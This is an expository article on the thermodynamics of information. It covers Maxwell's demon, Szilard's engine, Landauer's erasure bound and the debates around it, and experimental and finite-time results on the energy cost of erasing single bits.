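# The thermodynamic cost of memory and of information that does not predict

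## Information, heat and free energy in a physical memory

The thermodynamics of information is the branch of statistical physics that studies the energy needed to gather, keep, use and discard information. It began with a thought experiment in an 1867 letter by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. He imagined a being, later nicknamed Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules of a gas and works a small shutter in a wall, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One side gets hotter and the other colder without any work being done on the gas, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. The demon can sort the molecules only because it has information about each one.

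A physical reasoner stores what it knows in the states of some of its matter. Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, starts from the point that observers are physical entities and must use energy to operate. The best-known result about the energy needed for knowledge is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat released by erasing a memory, which is the same whatever the memory was about. Content does matter in a later result. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, showed that a system driven by a changing signal wastes work in proportion to the information it keeps about the present signal that does not help to predict the next one. Both results use the same few quantities, and a single particle with two possible positions is enough to define nearly all of them.

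### One bit in a double well

A memory is a system with two or more long-lived states that an outside device can tell apart. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, gives the bits on a hard drive and the four bases of DNA as examples, and adds that it must be possible to switch the memory from one state to another. The textbook model is a particle in a double well, an energy landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) takes this model from Rolf Landauer's original work and uses the usual labels, 0 for a particle in the left valley and 1 for a particle in the right.

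Such a memory is always surrounded by a heat bath, which is so large that its temperature T stays constant while it exchanges energy with the memory. The particle's energy can change in two ways. If an experimenter reshapes the landscape while the particle stays where it is, the change in energy is work, W. If the landscape stays fixed and molecules of the bath move the particle, the change is heat, Q. Both are counted as positive when energy flows into the memory, so conservation of energy gives ΔE = W + Q.

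The natural unit of energy here is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which is roughly the energy that a random collision with the bath delivers. IUPAC's glossary entry *Boltzmann constant* gives the constant as 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (a warm room), kT is therefore about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Still and colleagues estimate that splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 500 millielectronvolts, twenty times their figure of 25 millielectronvolts for kT.

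How long the memory lasts depends on the height of the barrier between its wells, measured in units of kT. *Transforming Metastable Memories* (2018) requires a barrier of at least several kT. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built such a memory from a silica bead of one micrometre radius in water, held by a laser beam that switched ten thousand times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart. With a barrier above 8 kT, the bead hopped between wells about once in 3,000 seconds. With a barrier of 2.2 kT, it hopped about every 10 seconds, too often for a good memory. With the high barrier, the bead settled within a well in about 0.08 seconds. A physical system is usable as a memory when it settles within a well much faster than it hops between wells.

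### Entropy and mutual information

Someone who has not looked at the bead can describe it only with probabilities. Entropy measures how much uncertainty those probabilities leave:

$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. A bead that is equally likely to be in either well has an entropy of one bit. The entropy is 0.469 bits if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and zero if the bead is certain to be in a particular well. Multiplying the entropy in nats by Boltzmann's constant converts it to joules per kelvin, the unit used in thermodynamics.

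Knowing something about one system often reduces the uncertainty about another. Mutual information is the size of that reduction:

$$I[X;Y] = H[X] - H[X|Y] = H[X] + H[Y] - H[X,Y]$$

Here H[X|Y] is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and H[X,Y] is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that Y carries as much information about X as X does about Y, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent.

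Take a fair bit X and a copy Y that comes out wrong 10% of the time. Before anyone reads the copy, the uncertainty about X is one bit. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, whichever value the copy shows, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

So the copy holds 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the original, or 0.368 nats. A 10% error rate destroys nearly half of the information, and a 50% error rate destroys all of it. A copy that is always wrong still holds a full bit, because its reader can flip it to recover the original.

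### Free energy away from equilibrium

Entropy connects to work through the second law. When the bath gives up heat Q its entropy falls by Q/T, and the total entropy of memory and bath cannot fall on average, so kΔH − Q/T ≥ 0 (with H in nats). Putting Q = ΔE − W into this gives W ≥ ΔE − kTΔH. The combination on the right is the change in a single quantity, the nonequilibrium free energy:

$$F = \langle E\rangle - kT\,H$$

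The free energy F of a memory is its average energy minus temperature times entropy, and this definition applies to any distribution over states. The second law then becomes W ≥ ΔF, where W is the work done on the memory. Equivalently, the work extracted is at most the decrease in F, as Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011) explain in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*. They also show that F exceeds its equilibrium value by kT times the relative entropy, $D[p\|q] = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, between the actual distribution p and the equilibrium distribution q, so more work can be extracted from a memory the more p differs from q by this measure.

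For a symmetric double well the energy is the same on both sides, so everything comes down to entropy.

| State of the bead | Entropy (bits) | Entropy (nats) | Free energy above a random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either well, 50 to 50 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One well favoured, 90 to 10 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.368 kT |
| One well for certain | 0 | 0 | 0.693 kT |

At 300 K the last entry is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bead known to be in one well has no more energy than a bead that could be in either, but knowing which well it is in makes it possible to draw heat from the bath and turn it into work.

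That chance can be lost. Dissipated work is the work put in beyond the gain in free energy, W − ΔF, and it cannot be recovered. Suppose the experimenter leaves a bead in the left well for a day. The bead hops back and forth until it is equally likely to be on either side, and F falls by kT ln 2. Since nobody has done any work, the dissipated work is kT ln 2. On average no heat has flowed either, so the only loss is the chance to extract work. Esposito and Van den Broeck make the same point with a gas of N particles confined to the left half of a box. If the wall vanishes and the gas spreads out, NkT ln 2 of possible work is permanently lost. If someone puts the wall back before the gas spreads and lets the gas push it slowly across the box, the gas delivers that amount of work.

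Still and colleagues distinguish dissipated work from the broader notion of work in excess of the equilibrium requirement. A driven system that ends up out of equilibrium may have absorbed more work than a very slow process would have needed, but it still stores some of the surplus as free energy. That part counts as dissipated only once the system has relaxed.

The Shannon entropy of a perfectly isolated system never changes under the exact laws of motion, so this inequality cannot be derived by simply equating Shannon entropy with an entropy that grows. Parrondo instead derives it by specifying what an outside observer loses track of: the correlations between memory and bath, and everything about the bath except its average energy. In practice, reaching W = ΔF requires a reversible process, and many nonequilibrium states relax before anyone could run one. Memories can last long enough.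 An experimenter with the bead of Bérut and colleagues can work slowly compared with 0.08 seconds and still finish long before 3,000 seconds.

### Correlation as a store of work

Now take two memories, X and Y, each equally likely to be in either of its wells, and suppose that they always agree. Someone who has only X sees a random bit, from which no work is to be had, and the same goes for Y. The pair is another matter. Its entropy is one bit where two independent random bits would have two. As long as the memories exert no forces on each other, so that their energies simply add, the formula for H[X,Y] gives

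$$F[X,Y] = F[X] + F[Y] + kT\,I[X;Y]$$

with the mutual information in nats. Every nat of correlation is therefore worth up to kT of work. *Biochemical Szilard engines for memory-limited inference* (2018), which applies the formula to molecules, stresses that the last term is a real contribution to the free energy of a physical system. For the perfect pair it comes to kT ln 2, and for the copy with 10% errors to 0.368 kT. The store belongs to neither memory separately, and to draw on it a device has to let the state of one decide what it does to the other.

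### Szilard's engine

The physicist Leo Szilard described such a device decades before anyone wrote the formula down. He had finished the work by 1922, according to Still, in *To Work is to Think*, but it reached print only in 1929 and won recognition late. Its subject is what physicists now call an information engine, a machine that uses recorded information to turn heat into work. Szilard (1964), in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, the English translation, reduced Maxwell's gas to one particle in a box that touches a heat bath at temperature T. A cycle goes like this:

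1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the particle in one half.
2. The operator finds out which half, and pushes a lever to one side or the other accordingly.
3. The lever links the partition to a weight so that the partition can move only towards the empty half. The particle bounces against it and drives it slowly along, the weight rises, and heat from the bath replaces the energy that the particle loses.
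4. When the partition reaches the end of the box the operator removes it, and the particle has the whole volume V to itself again.

A one-particle gas in a volume V′ exerts an average pressure of kT/V′, so the work gained is

$$\int_{V/2}^{V}\frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT\ln 2$$

This is the most work the engine can deliver. A fast expansion delivers less, because extracting the full amount requires the weight to balance the pressure at every moment.

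The lever is needed because, by halfway through step 3, the particle is moving through space that used to be empty, and its present position no longer shows which way the partition should go. Only the lever's position still shows this. Szilard called this "a sort of a memory faculty", meaning that one coordinate records the earlier value of another. He also insisted that it doesn't require a mind, since the human operator only couples the lever's position to the particle's, and a machine could do the same.

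Step 2 creates one bit of mutual information between the lever and the particle, which corresponds to kT ln 2 of free energy. Step 3 uses up this free energy. At the end of the cycle the particle may be anywhere, whatever the lever's position, so the two are no longer correlated.

A faulty measurement shows that the exchange rate holds for partial knowledge too. Suppose that the operator reads the wrong half 10% of the time. Driving the partition all the way across would be a disaster, because in the bad cases it would squeeze the particle towards zero volume at unlimited cost. The best plan is to stop when the half that supposedly holds the particle has grown to 90% of the box. Nine times in ten the particle's space grows from 0.5V to 0.9V, and one time in ten it shrinks from 0.5V to 0.1V. The average gain is

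$$kT\left[0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right] = (0.529 - 0.161)\,kT = 0.368\,kT$$

which is the mutual information of the faulty copy, in nats, times kT.

Some physicists have objected that a single particle in Szilard's engine produces only occasional collisions, not a steady pressure. de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, reply that linking many such engines together averages the fluctuations out. A harder objection is that the particle is in one half as soon as the partition goes in, whether or not anyone knows which, so the entropy looks subjective. They answer that a quantum treatment removes this difficulty and confirms Szilard's conclusion. It also shows that inserting the partition takes some work, which the classical account leaves out. The engine has been built, and they describe an experiment with two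 metal islands and one extra electron that can tunnel between them. A detector finds the electron, a quick change of voltage traps it, and a slow return of the voltage draws heat from the bath, yielding kT ln 2 of work per bit with a fidelity of 75%.

After these steps, the particle is back in its initial state, the weight is higher, and the bath has lost kT ln 2 of heat. But the lever is still where the measurement put it, so the machine as a whole has not completed a cycle. Under the second law, only a machine that returns fully to its initial state is barred from turning heat from a bath at one temperature entirely into work.

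## The minimum heat for erasing a memory

To complete Szilard's cycle, the operator has to return the lever to where it was before the measurement. The lever may be on either side, and the same procedure has to work in both cases, so it turns two possible states into one. Physicists call this erasure. It releases a minimum amount of heat, and the work it requires exactly cancels the engine's gain.

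### Landauer's bound

The minimum follows directly from the second law in the form kΔH − Q/T ≥ 0. Erasure lowers the memory's entropy, so ΔH is negative, and the heat released to the bath, −Q, satisfies

$$-Q \ge kT\,(H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}})$$

A lever equally likely to be on either side has an entropy of ln 2 nats before the reset and zero afterwards. The reset therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 0.693 kT. The lever's energy is the same before and after, so the operator has to supply at least kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the engine delivered.

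A slow enough procedure reaches the minimum. del Rio, Åberg and colleagues (2010), in *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy*, describe one for a particle with two states of equal energy in contact with a heat bath. The operator slowly raises the energy of the unwanted state. When that state is at height E, the particle occupies it with probability 1/(1 + e^{E/kT}), and raising it takes work only while the particle is there. The total is

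$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dE}{1+e^{E/kT}} = kT\ln 2$$

Once the unwanted state is empty, the operator isolates the particle from the bath and lowers that state's energy again without doing work. The operator does not need to know where the particle started.

Landauer's own 1961 argument was about computers. According to *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011), Landauer separated the physical variables that carry a computer's data from all the others, including those of its surroundings. The laws of motion for the whole system never merge two states into one, and they keep its total entropy constant. If an operation sends two data states to one, the data-carrying variables lose entropy, so the other variables must gain at least as much. The gain usually takes the form of heat, but Bennett points out that a machine could instead disorder the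 arrangement of something in its surroundings.

### Biased bits and lopsided memories

The inequality holds for any starting distribution. *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* (Sagawa, 2017) derives it from stochastic thermodynamics, which extends the laws of heat and work to small, fluctuating systems. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so erasing it releases at least 0.325 kT of heat on average, less than half the minimum for a fair bit.

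Reaching this lower figure takes a procedure fitted to the odds. Sagawa's general recipe is to change the energies suddenly so that the current distribution becomes the equilibrium one, and to go slowly from there. Suppose that the memory is to end up as 1:

1. The operator suddenly raises state 0 by kT ln 9, about 2.2 kT. One time in ten the particle is in that state and goes up with it, so this takes 0.220 kT of work on average.
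2. At this height, odds of 90 to 10 are exactly the equilibrium odds. The operator can let the particle move between the states without changing them.
3. The operator slowly raises state 0 the rest of the way, which takes kT ln(10/9), or 0.105 kT.

The procedure releases a total of 0.325 kT of heat on average: 0.105 kT if the bit was 1 and 2.303 kT if it was 0.

Erasing a bit with a procedure designed for different odds releases more heat than necessary. The procedure for a fair bit releases 0.693 kT even when the bit has 90-to-10 odds, which is 0.368 kT more than the minimum. The procedure for 90-to-10 odds releases an average of 1.204 kT on a fair bit, which is 0.511 kT more than the minimum. For this reason, *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) treats thermodynamic reversibility as a property of a process and its starting distribution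 together.

The figure of kT ln 2 per random bit also assumes that the memory's two states are alike. Sagawa considers a particle in a box with a dividing wall, where the left part, which stands for 0, takes up a fraction t of the volume. Resetting a fair bit to 0 then releases at least

$$kT\ln 2 + \frac{kT}{2}\ln\frac{1-t}{t}$$

For t = 0.8 this is zero, because the particle always ends up in the larger part, where the greater uncertainty about its position offsets the lost uncertainty about which part it is in. Landauer's bound still holds if H is the memory's total entropy, including the entropy within each logical state. The memories below are symmetric unless stated otherwise.

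### Two kinds of irreversibility

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. NOT is logically reversible, because flipping the result recovers the original. Erasure and AND are irreversible; AND, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. If the four inputs are equally likely, the entropy falls from 1.386 nats to 0.562 nats, so an AND gate that discards its inputs must release at least 0.824 kT of heat.

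A process is thermodynamically irreversible if it increases the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings. Slowly erasing a random bit does not increase this total, because the heat bath gains exactly the entropy that the memory loses. Running the procedure backwards draws kT ln 2 of heat out of the bath and leaves a random bit. This restores the original distribution but not the particular value the bit had before, so *Generalising Landauer's Principle* classes the backward process as logically indeterministic. A NOT operation performed quickly can produce a lot of entropy even though it loses no information. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* concludes that neither kind of reversibility implies the other.

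The heat in Landauer's bound isn't necessarily dissipated work, because slow erasure of a random bit stores all of the operator's work in the memory as free energy. Bennett stresses that the waste comes from using the same procedure on data whose value is already known. Such data have no entropy to lose, so the whole kT ln 2 is dissipated. He compares this to letting a gas expand freely and then doing work to compress it again. Ordinary computers constantly erase data of this kind, because their intermediate results follow from the program and its input.

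### Computing without erasing

Bennett's remedy is to rewrite the program in logically reversible steps, which is possible for any deterministic computation if it keeps a copy of its input. For AND, the machine keeps both input bits and writes the answer into a blank third bit, so no two states merge.

A long reversible computation fills its workspace with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the reversible steps avoided. Bennett's solution is to run the program forwards, copy the answer into a blank register, and then run the program backwards, so that each step removes the intermediate result it had written. This leaves the input, the answer and an empty workspace. According to Bennett, this need not take much more time or memory than the original program. He and others have designed hypothetical machines that could run such programs while dissipating less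 heat per step the slower they run, with the amount approaching zero. Bennett gives a natural example, the copying of DNA into RNA, in which the chemical reactions appear to be reversible in practice.

Running backwards works because a machine can uncompute a record by using the record's source to clear it. Bennett writes copying as y := y + x, where y starts out blank, and the reverse as y := y − x. For single bits, both operations flip y whenever x is 1. If y is a faithful copy of x, the reverse step leaves y blank whatever its value was, and a slow enough machine can do this without producing heat. This way of clearing the record works only if x still exists and has the value it had when the machine copied it.

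Some authors would not call this erasure. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016), for example, counts an erasure as failed if a copy survives in the memory of whoever carries it out. The disagreement is about definition, since the register is blank and ready for reuse either way.

### Erasing with help from a correlated system

Often the source of a record has changed a little. Suppose that X is a fair bit and that its partner Y agrees with it 90% of the time, perhaps because Y was the source and has flipped since then in one case out of ten. An operator who ignores Y pays 0.693 kT to erase X. With access to Y, the operator can do better:

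1. Flip X whenever Y is 1. X is now 0 if the two agreed and 1 if they did not, so it is 0 with probability 0.9.
2. Erase this biased bit with the procedure fitted to its odds, for 0.325 kT.

Y has not changed, and X is blank. In general, the minimum work for erasing a symmetric memory X with the help of Y is

$$W \ge kT\,H[X|Y] = kT\,(H[X] - I[X;Y])$$

with the entropies in nats. Only the uncertainty that remains once Y is known has to leave as heat.

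The work needed to erase a memory therefore depends on who erases it. Del Rio and colleagues imagine Alice, who knows the state of a particle and can reset it with a simple flip that takes no work, and Bob, who doesn't know the state and needs kT ln 2 of work to reset it. As with Szilard's lever, knowledge here means a physical record, and a machine connected to that record can carry out operations that would be impossible without it.

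The saving in the example is 0.368 kT, which is kT times the mutual information between X and Y. Both methods leave X blank, Y random and no correlation between them. The free energy of the pair therefore rises by 0.325 kT either way, because blanking X adds 0.693 kT and losing the correlation removes 0.368 kT. The operator who ignores Y puts in 0.693 kT and so dissipates 0.368 kT, which is the work the correlation could have provided.

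This loss can occur without any erasure. If Y flips at random until it agrees with X only half the time, the lower-heat method no longer works, and clearing X releases at least the full 0.693 kT of heat. The later result about information that does not predict depends on a loss of this kind.

In quantum mechanics, the formula can give a negative value. If a particle is maximally entangled with part of the operator's memory, the conditional entropy is minus one bit. Del Rio and colleagues show how to extract 2kT ln 2 of work from the entangled pair and then use kT ln 2 of it to reset the particle, for a net gain of kT ln 2. This uses up the entanglement, so the operator cannot repeat the process.

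### Does measurement or erasure carry the cost?

For much of the twentieth century, physicists thought that Maxwell's demon had to increase entropy to acquire information. Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin attributed the increase to the light the demon needs to see a molecule. Szilard's paper is usually read the same way, though Bennett notes that in its detailed mathematics the entropy increases when the device resets. Bennett argued instead that measurement is a kind of copying, which can be reversible if the memory starts out blank, and that the entropy increase comes from erasing the memory.

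Both views turn out to be special cases. Sagawa sets out a pair of bounds that he derived with Masahito Ueda in 2009:

$$W_{\text{measure}} \ge \Delta F_{\text{memory}} + kT\,I \qquad\qquad W_{\text{erase}} \ge -\Delta F_{\text{memory}}$$

Here I is the information gained, in nats, and ΔF is the change in the memory's own free energy as it takes the record. That change depends on how the memory is built, but it cancels when the two bounds are added:

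$$W_{\text{measure}} + W_{\text{erase}} \ge kT\,I$$

The table applies these bounds to Szilard's engine with three different memories.

| Memory | Least work to measure | Least work to erase | Least total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves, no errors | 0 | 0.693 kT | 0.693 kT |
| Parts of 80% and 20%, no errors | 0.693 kT | 0 | 0.693 kT |
| Equal halves, 10% errors | −0.325 kT | 0.693 kT | 0.368 kT |

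The lopsided memory starts with its particle in the larger part. Half the time, the particle stays there. The other half, the device has to squeeze it into a space a quarter of the size, which takes kT ln 4 of work, so the average is kT ln 2. Measurement then requires all the work, and erasure requires none. The negative entry for the faulty memory means that measurement can yield work, because a blank memory loses free energy when it takes in some randomness from the bath. In every case, the minimum total work for measurement and erasure equals the maximum work that the engine can extract using the record.

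A device may also have no separate erasure step. In an engine that Still analyses, each new record overwrites the last one, and making the record releases heat of at least kT times the information captured. According to Sagawa, measurement and work extraction each obey the second law, as long as mutual information is included in the accounting. On this view, erasure isn't needed to explain why the demon fails, although a device that reuses its memory must still release the minimum heat for the whole cycle.

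### The objections of Earman and Norton

The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes the principle as widely accepted but still criticized. The most persistent critics are the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, who made their case in two papers published in 1998 and 1999.

One of their objections is that the principle is circular. If the demon obeys the second law, that law already implies that the demon must fail, so no principle about erasure is needed. If the demon doesn't obey the second law, a principle derived from that law doesn't bind it either. Bennett thinks this objection has the most merit, and he accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defends it as a way to correct the common belief that every elementary act of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy. The objection counts against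 using the principle as independent support for the second law, but someone who accepts that law can still use the principle to find the minimum heat for erasing a memory.

The second law that the argument needs can also be proved. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, starts with a memory and a heat bath that are uncorrelated, so their entropies add up to the total. The laws of mechanics keep the total constant. Any correlations that form make the sum of the separate entropies larger than the total, so the bath must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. A bath that starts in equilibrium must take in at least T times as much energy as it gains in entropy, and Landauer's bound follows. *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics* concludes that a critic has to reject at least one postulate of statistical mechanics. The proof requires the memory and bath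 to start out uncorrelated, so it does not rule out the claims, mentioned in the 2025 review, that a memory entangled with its environment can absorb heat during erasure.

Earman and Norton also proposed a demon that seems to avoid erasure. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each program runs for only one value of the memory, so it can reset that value reversibly. Bennett replies that both programs then return to the same first instruction, and the machine's state no longer shows which program it was running. This merger is logically irreversible, so the minimum heat is released at that step.

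Their other main objection is that the standard analysis neglects thermal fluctuations. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* quotes their complaint that Bennett treats memories as thermal systems but ignores the thermal behaviour of the device that senses the molecule. Norton (2025) quantifies the problem in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*. At molecular scales, a process that creates entropy ΔS is e^{ΔS/k} times as likely to be found complete as back at its start. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's figure. Norton concludes that no real procedure can approach the bound.

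This objection threatens a well-known proof that James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman published in 2007. They connect the memory to a one-particle gas and go through a cycle:

1. A partition divides the gas, leaving the particle on one side or the other at random.
2. The particle's position determines which state the memory goes into.
3. The memory's state determines which way the gas expands, and the gas absorbs heat from the bath.
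4. The memory is erased.

Everything is now back where it started, so by the second law the cycle cannot, on average, have turned heat into work. Erasure must therefore have used at least as much work as the expansion produced. Norton objects that fluctuations would spoil the reversible expansion in step 3. Ladyman and Katie Robertson replied in 2014 that he had not shown this.

Myrvold gives a replacement for the disputed step. An electric field slowly pushes a charged particle to one side of its box, someone removes the partition, and the field slowly returns to zero. The heat absorbed may vary wildly from run to run, but its average comes as close to the ideal value as anyone likes if the field is strong enough and changes slowly enough. Landauer's bound is about averages, so large fluctuations do not contradict it. Myrvold's version of the bound, for any procedure that takes several distinguishable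 states to one, is

$$\sum_i e^{-\delta_i/k} \le 1$$

where δᵢ is the average entropy created when the memory starts in state i. The costs of 0.105 kT and 2.303 kT in the biased-bit procedure correspond to δ values of 0.105k and 2.303k, which make the sum exactly 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A procedure can be cheap for either state, but not for both.

Myrvold's reply seems to succeed for a memory that an outside agent controls, the situation Landauer's bound describes. His analysis leaves out whatever produces the field. Norton includes the whole apparatus and has it move from stage to stage on its own, so the two are partly answering different questions. Bennett also has models of self-contained machines, which jitter back and forth at random while a weak spring pulls them slowly forwards. The energy they dissipate per step tends to zero as the pull weakens. But he admits that such idealised models rule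 out hardware errors by assuming infinitely high energy barriers. It therefore remains an open question how close a complete, self-driven machine could come to the bound, even setting aside the extra heat that speed and reliability require in practice.

Norton's most recent objection concerns the biased bit. He denies that uncertainty about which state a memory is in counts as thermodynamic entropy. He argues that if a molecule trapped on one side of a partition already had the entropy of a gas filling the whole box, no increase in entropy would drive it to spread out once the partition was removed. In his view, erasure releases heat because one procedure has to work for both states. The minimum would then be kT ln 2 however likely each state is, and he knows of no procedure that erases a biased bit with less heat.

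He objects that the procedure that moves a partition needs different equipment depending on which side the molecule is on. The procedure that raises an energy level follows the same schedule in both cases, so it seems to avoid this objection, provided that an outside source may supply different amounts of work. But it releases much more heat when erasing a 0 than a 1, so it fails another of his requirements, that erasure leave the surroundings in the same state whichever value was stored, and by that standard it isn't a full erasure. The average heat per bit over many bits is still 0.325 kT, and Sagawa reports that an experiment has directly confirmed the general inequality for symmetric memories. The lower figure is therefore sound as an average energy requirement, whether or not the entropy in the formula is a physical property of each single bit.

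## What speed, reliability and storage add to the cost

Landauer's bound is the minimum average heat released by an erasure that never fails and has unlimited time. A practical memory has limited time for each erasure, sometimes ends up in the wrong state, and has to hold its contents between uses. Experiments on single bits show how much energy these conditions add.

### Measuring the heat from one bit

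A heat of kT ln 2 is far too small for a thermometer to register. Experimenters instead record a particle's path through an energy landscape they control, and calculate the work and heat from the path and the landscape.

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, carried out the first such test of erasure, using the silica bead in water described earlier. Each erasure went like this:

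1. They dimmed the laser over one second, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT.
2. They moved the cell of water faster and faster for between 5 and 40 seconds, so that its drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well.
3. They stopped the cell and raised the barrier again over one second.

Bérut and colleagues typically averaged over more than 600 cycles, giving equal weight to beads that started in each well. The mean heat fell towards kT ln 2 as the push got longer. In their later account, they fit the results with a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the push's duration. The constant was 0.72 kT, and the individual measurements were uncertain by about 0.15 kT.

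About 5% of the beads ended up in the wrong well, mostly because they escaped while the barrier was still rising. Simulations gave a success rate of 94% with a barrier of 8 kT and 99% with one of 15 kT. Errors matter for the comparison with theory, because an erasure that sometimes fails leaves some entropy in the memory and can release less heat. For a success rate r the minimum is

$$kT\,[\ln 2 + r\ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)]$$

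which is only 0.495 kT at 95%. The team got round this by averaging the heat over successful trials alone, as an approximation to perfect erasure. In their slowest run, with a success rate of about 80%, the successful trials released 0.59 kT and all trials together 0.26 kT, against a minimum of 0.19 kT. So the experiment is consistent with the bound, but the figure of 0.72 kT is a less direct test than it looks.

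Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem with a higher barrier. Their double well was virtual. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert there, and electrodes applied this force for the next 10 milliseconds. With a barrier of 13 kT, spontaneous hops were about a hundred times rarer than the longest erasure cycle required, and the particles all ended in the chosen well. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

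They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the landscape. The particle then ended in either well at random, so the bit's entropy was the same before and after, and the work extrapolated to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is probably the most convincing part of the experiment, because it indicates that handling the particle slowly took almost no work and that nearly all of the 0.71 kT came from reducing two states to one.

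The bead and the fluorescent particle both move through water, where drag stops any motion almost at once. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a memory that keeps moving for a while, a microscopic cantilever that vibrates in air 1,090 times a second. A laser measures its deflection, and a feedback loop switches the voltage on a nearby electrode to create a double well with a barrier of 12.5 kT. The simplest protocol for erasing the bit merges the two wells, then separates them with a bias that keeps the cantilever on the chosen side. This protocol comes within 1% of Landauer's bound when it is performed slowly enough.

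| Experiment | Barrier | Energy in the slow limit | Duration for an excess of 0.2 kT | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues, bead | over 8 kT | 0.72 kT | about 40 s | about 5% |
| Jun and colleagues, feedback trap | 13 kT | 0.71 kT | about 100 s | none seen |
| Barros and colleagues, cantilever | 12.5 kT | 0.69 kT | about 0.02 s | under 0.1% |

The durations come from each team's fitted curve, which for the cantilever is a fit to simulations of the simple protocol. The cantilever is much faster because its drag is much weaker and its wells are only about 10 nanometres apart.

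None of these figures includes the energy the equipment used. The laser in the bead experiment had a power of up to 48 milliwatts, or about 10¹⁹ kT per second. The experiments therefore support the bound for a memory that an outside agent controls, but they don't settle Norton's question of how little a complete, self-driven machine could dissipate.

### Why faster erasure costs more

Erasing a bit means moving a particle that may be in the wrong well. In water, the drag force on the particle is proportional to its speed, which is Δx/τ if it moves a distance Δx in time τ. The energy lost to drag is the force times the distance, so it is proportional to (Δx)²/τ, and halving the time doubles the loss.

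Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, turned this estimate into limits on the least work that any protocol needs, assuming that the experimenter can give the landscape any shape at any moment:

$$\ln 2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{2D\tau} \;\le\; \frac{W_{\min}}{kT} \;\le\; \ln 2 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{D\tau}$$

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, roughly the square of half the distance between the wells. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the particle wanders and is smaller when drag is stronger. τ is the duration of the protocol.

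In the feedback trap of Jun and colleagues, the wells lay 2.5 micrometres either side of the centre, so Var(x) was about 6.25 square micrometres. D was about 1.7 square micrometres per second. For an erasure lasting 14.7 seconds, the two limits on the excess are

$$\frac{6.25}{2 \times 1.7 \times 14.7} = 0.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2 \times 6.25}{1.7 \times 14.7} = 0.5$$

The best possible protocol would therefore take between 0.82 kT and 1.19 kT of work. The team's fitted curve gives about 2.1 kT at this duration, an excess of 1.39 kT. An erasure ten times slower would have an excess of about 0.14 kT. Proesmans and colleagues estimate that the excess was about three times the optimum for slow erasure in this experiment and nearly six times the optimum in the 2012 bead experiment.

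The two limits differ by a factor of four because the best slow and fast protocols move the particle different distances. The slow protocol carries the particle from the wrong well to the middle of the right one. The very fast protocol pushes it just over the boundary and lets it slide down afterwards, which halves the distance and cuts the loss to a quarter. The fast protocol needs sudden jumps in the landscape and a sharp temporary barrier to stop the particle from slipping back, which real equipment can only approximate.

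Most equipment can't reshape the landscape at will either. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, allow only a tilt and a change of curvature. For very fast erasure with a required success rate p, they find

$$\frac{W_{\min}}{kT} \approx \frac{1}{D\tau}\,\frac{m_2\,q^2}{m_2+q^2}$$

where m₂ is the mean squared distance from the centre at the start and q marks the point beyond which a fraction 1 − p of the particles begin, on the wrong side. As p approaches 1 this tends to m₂/Dτ, twice the cost under full control. The reason is that a tilt or a squeeze also moves the particles that were already on the correct side.

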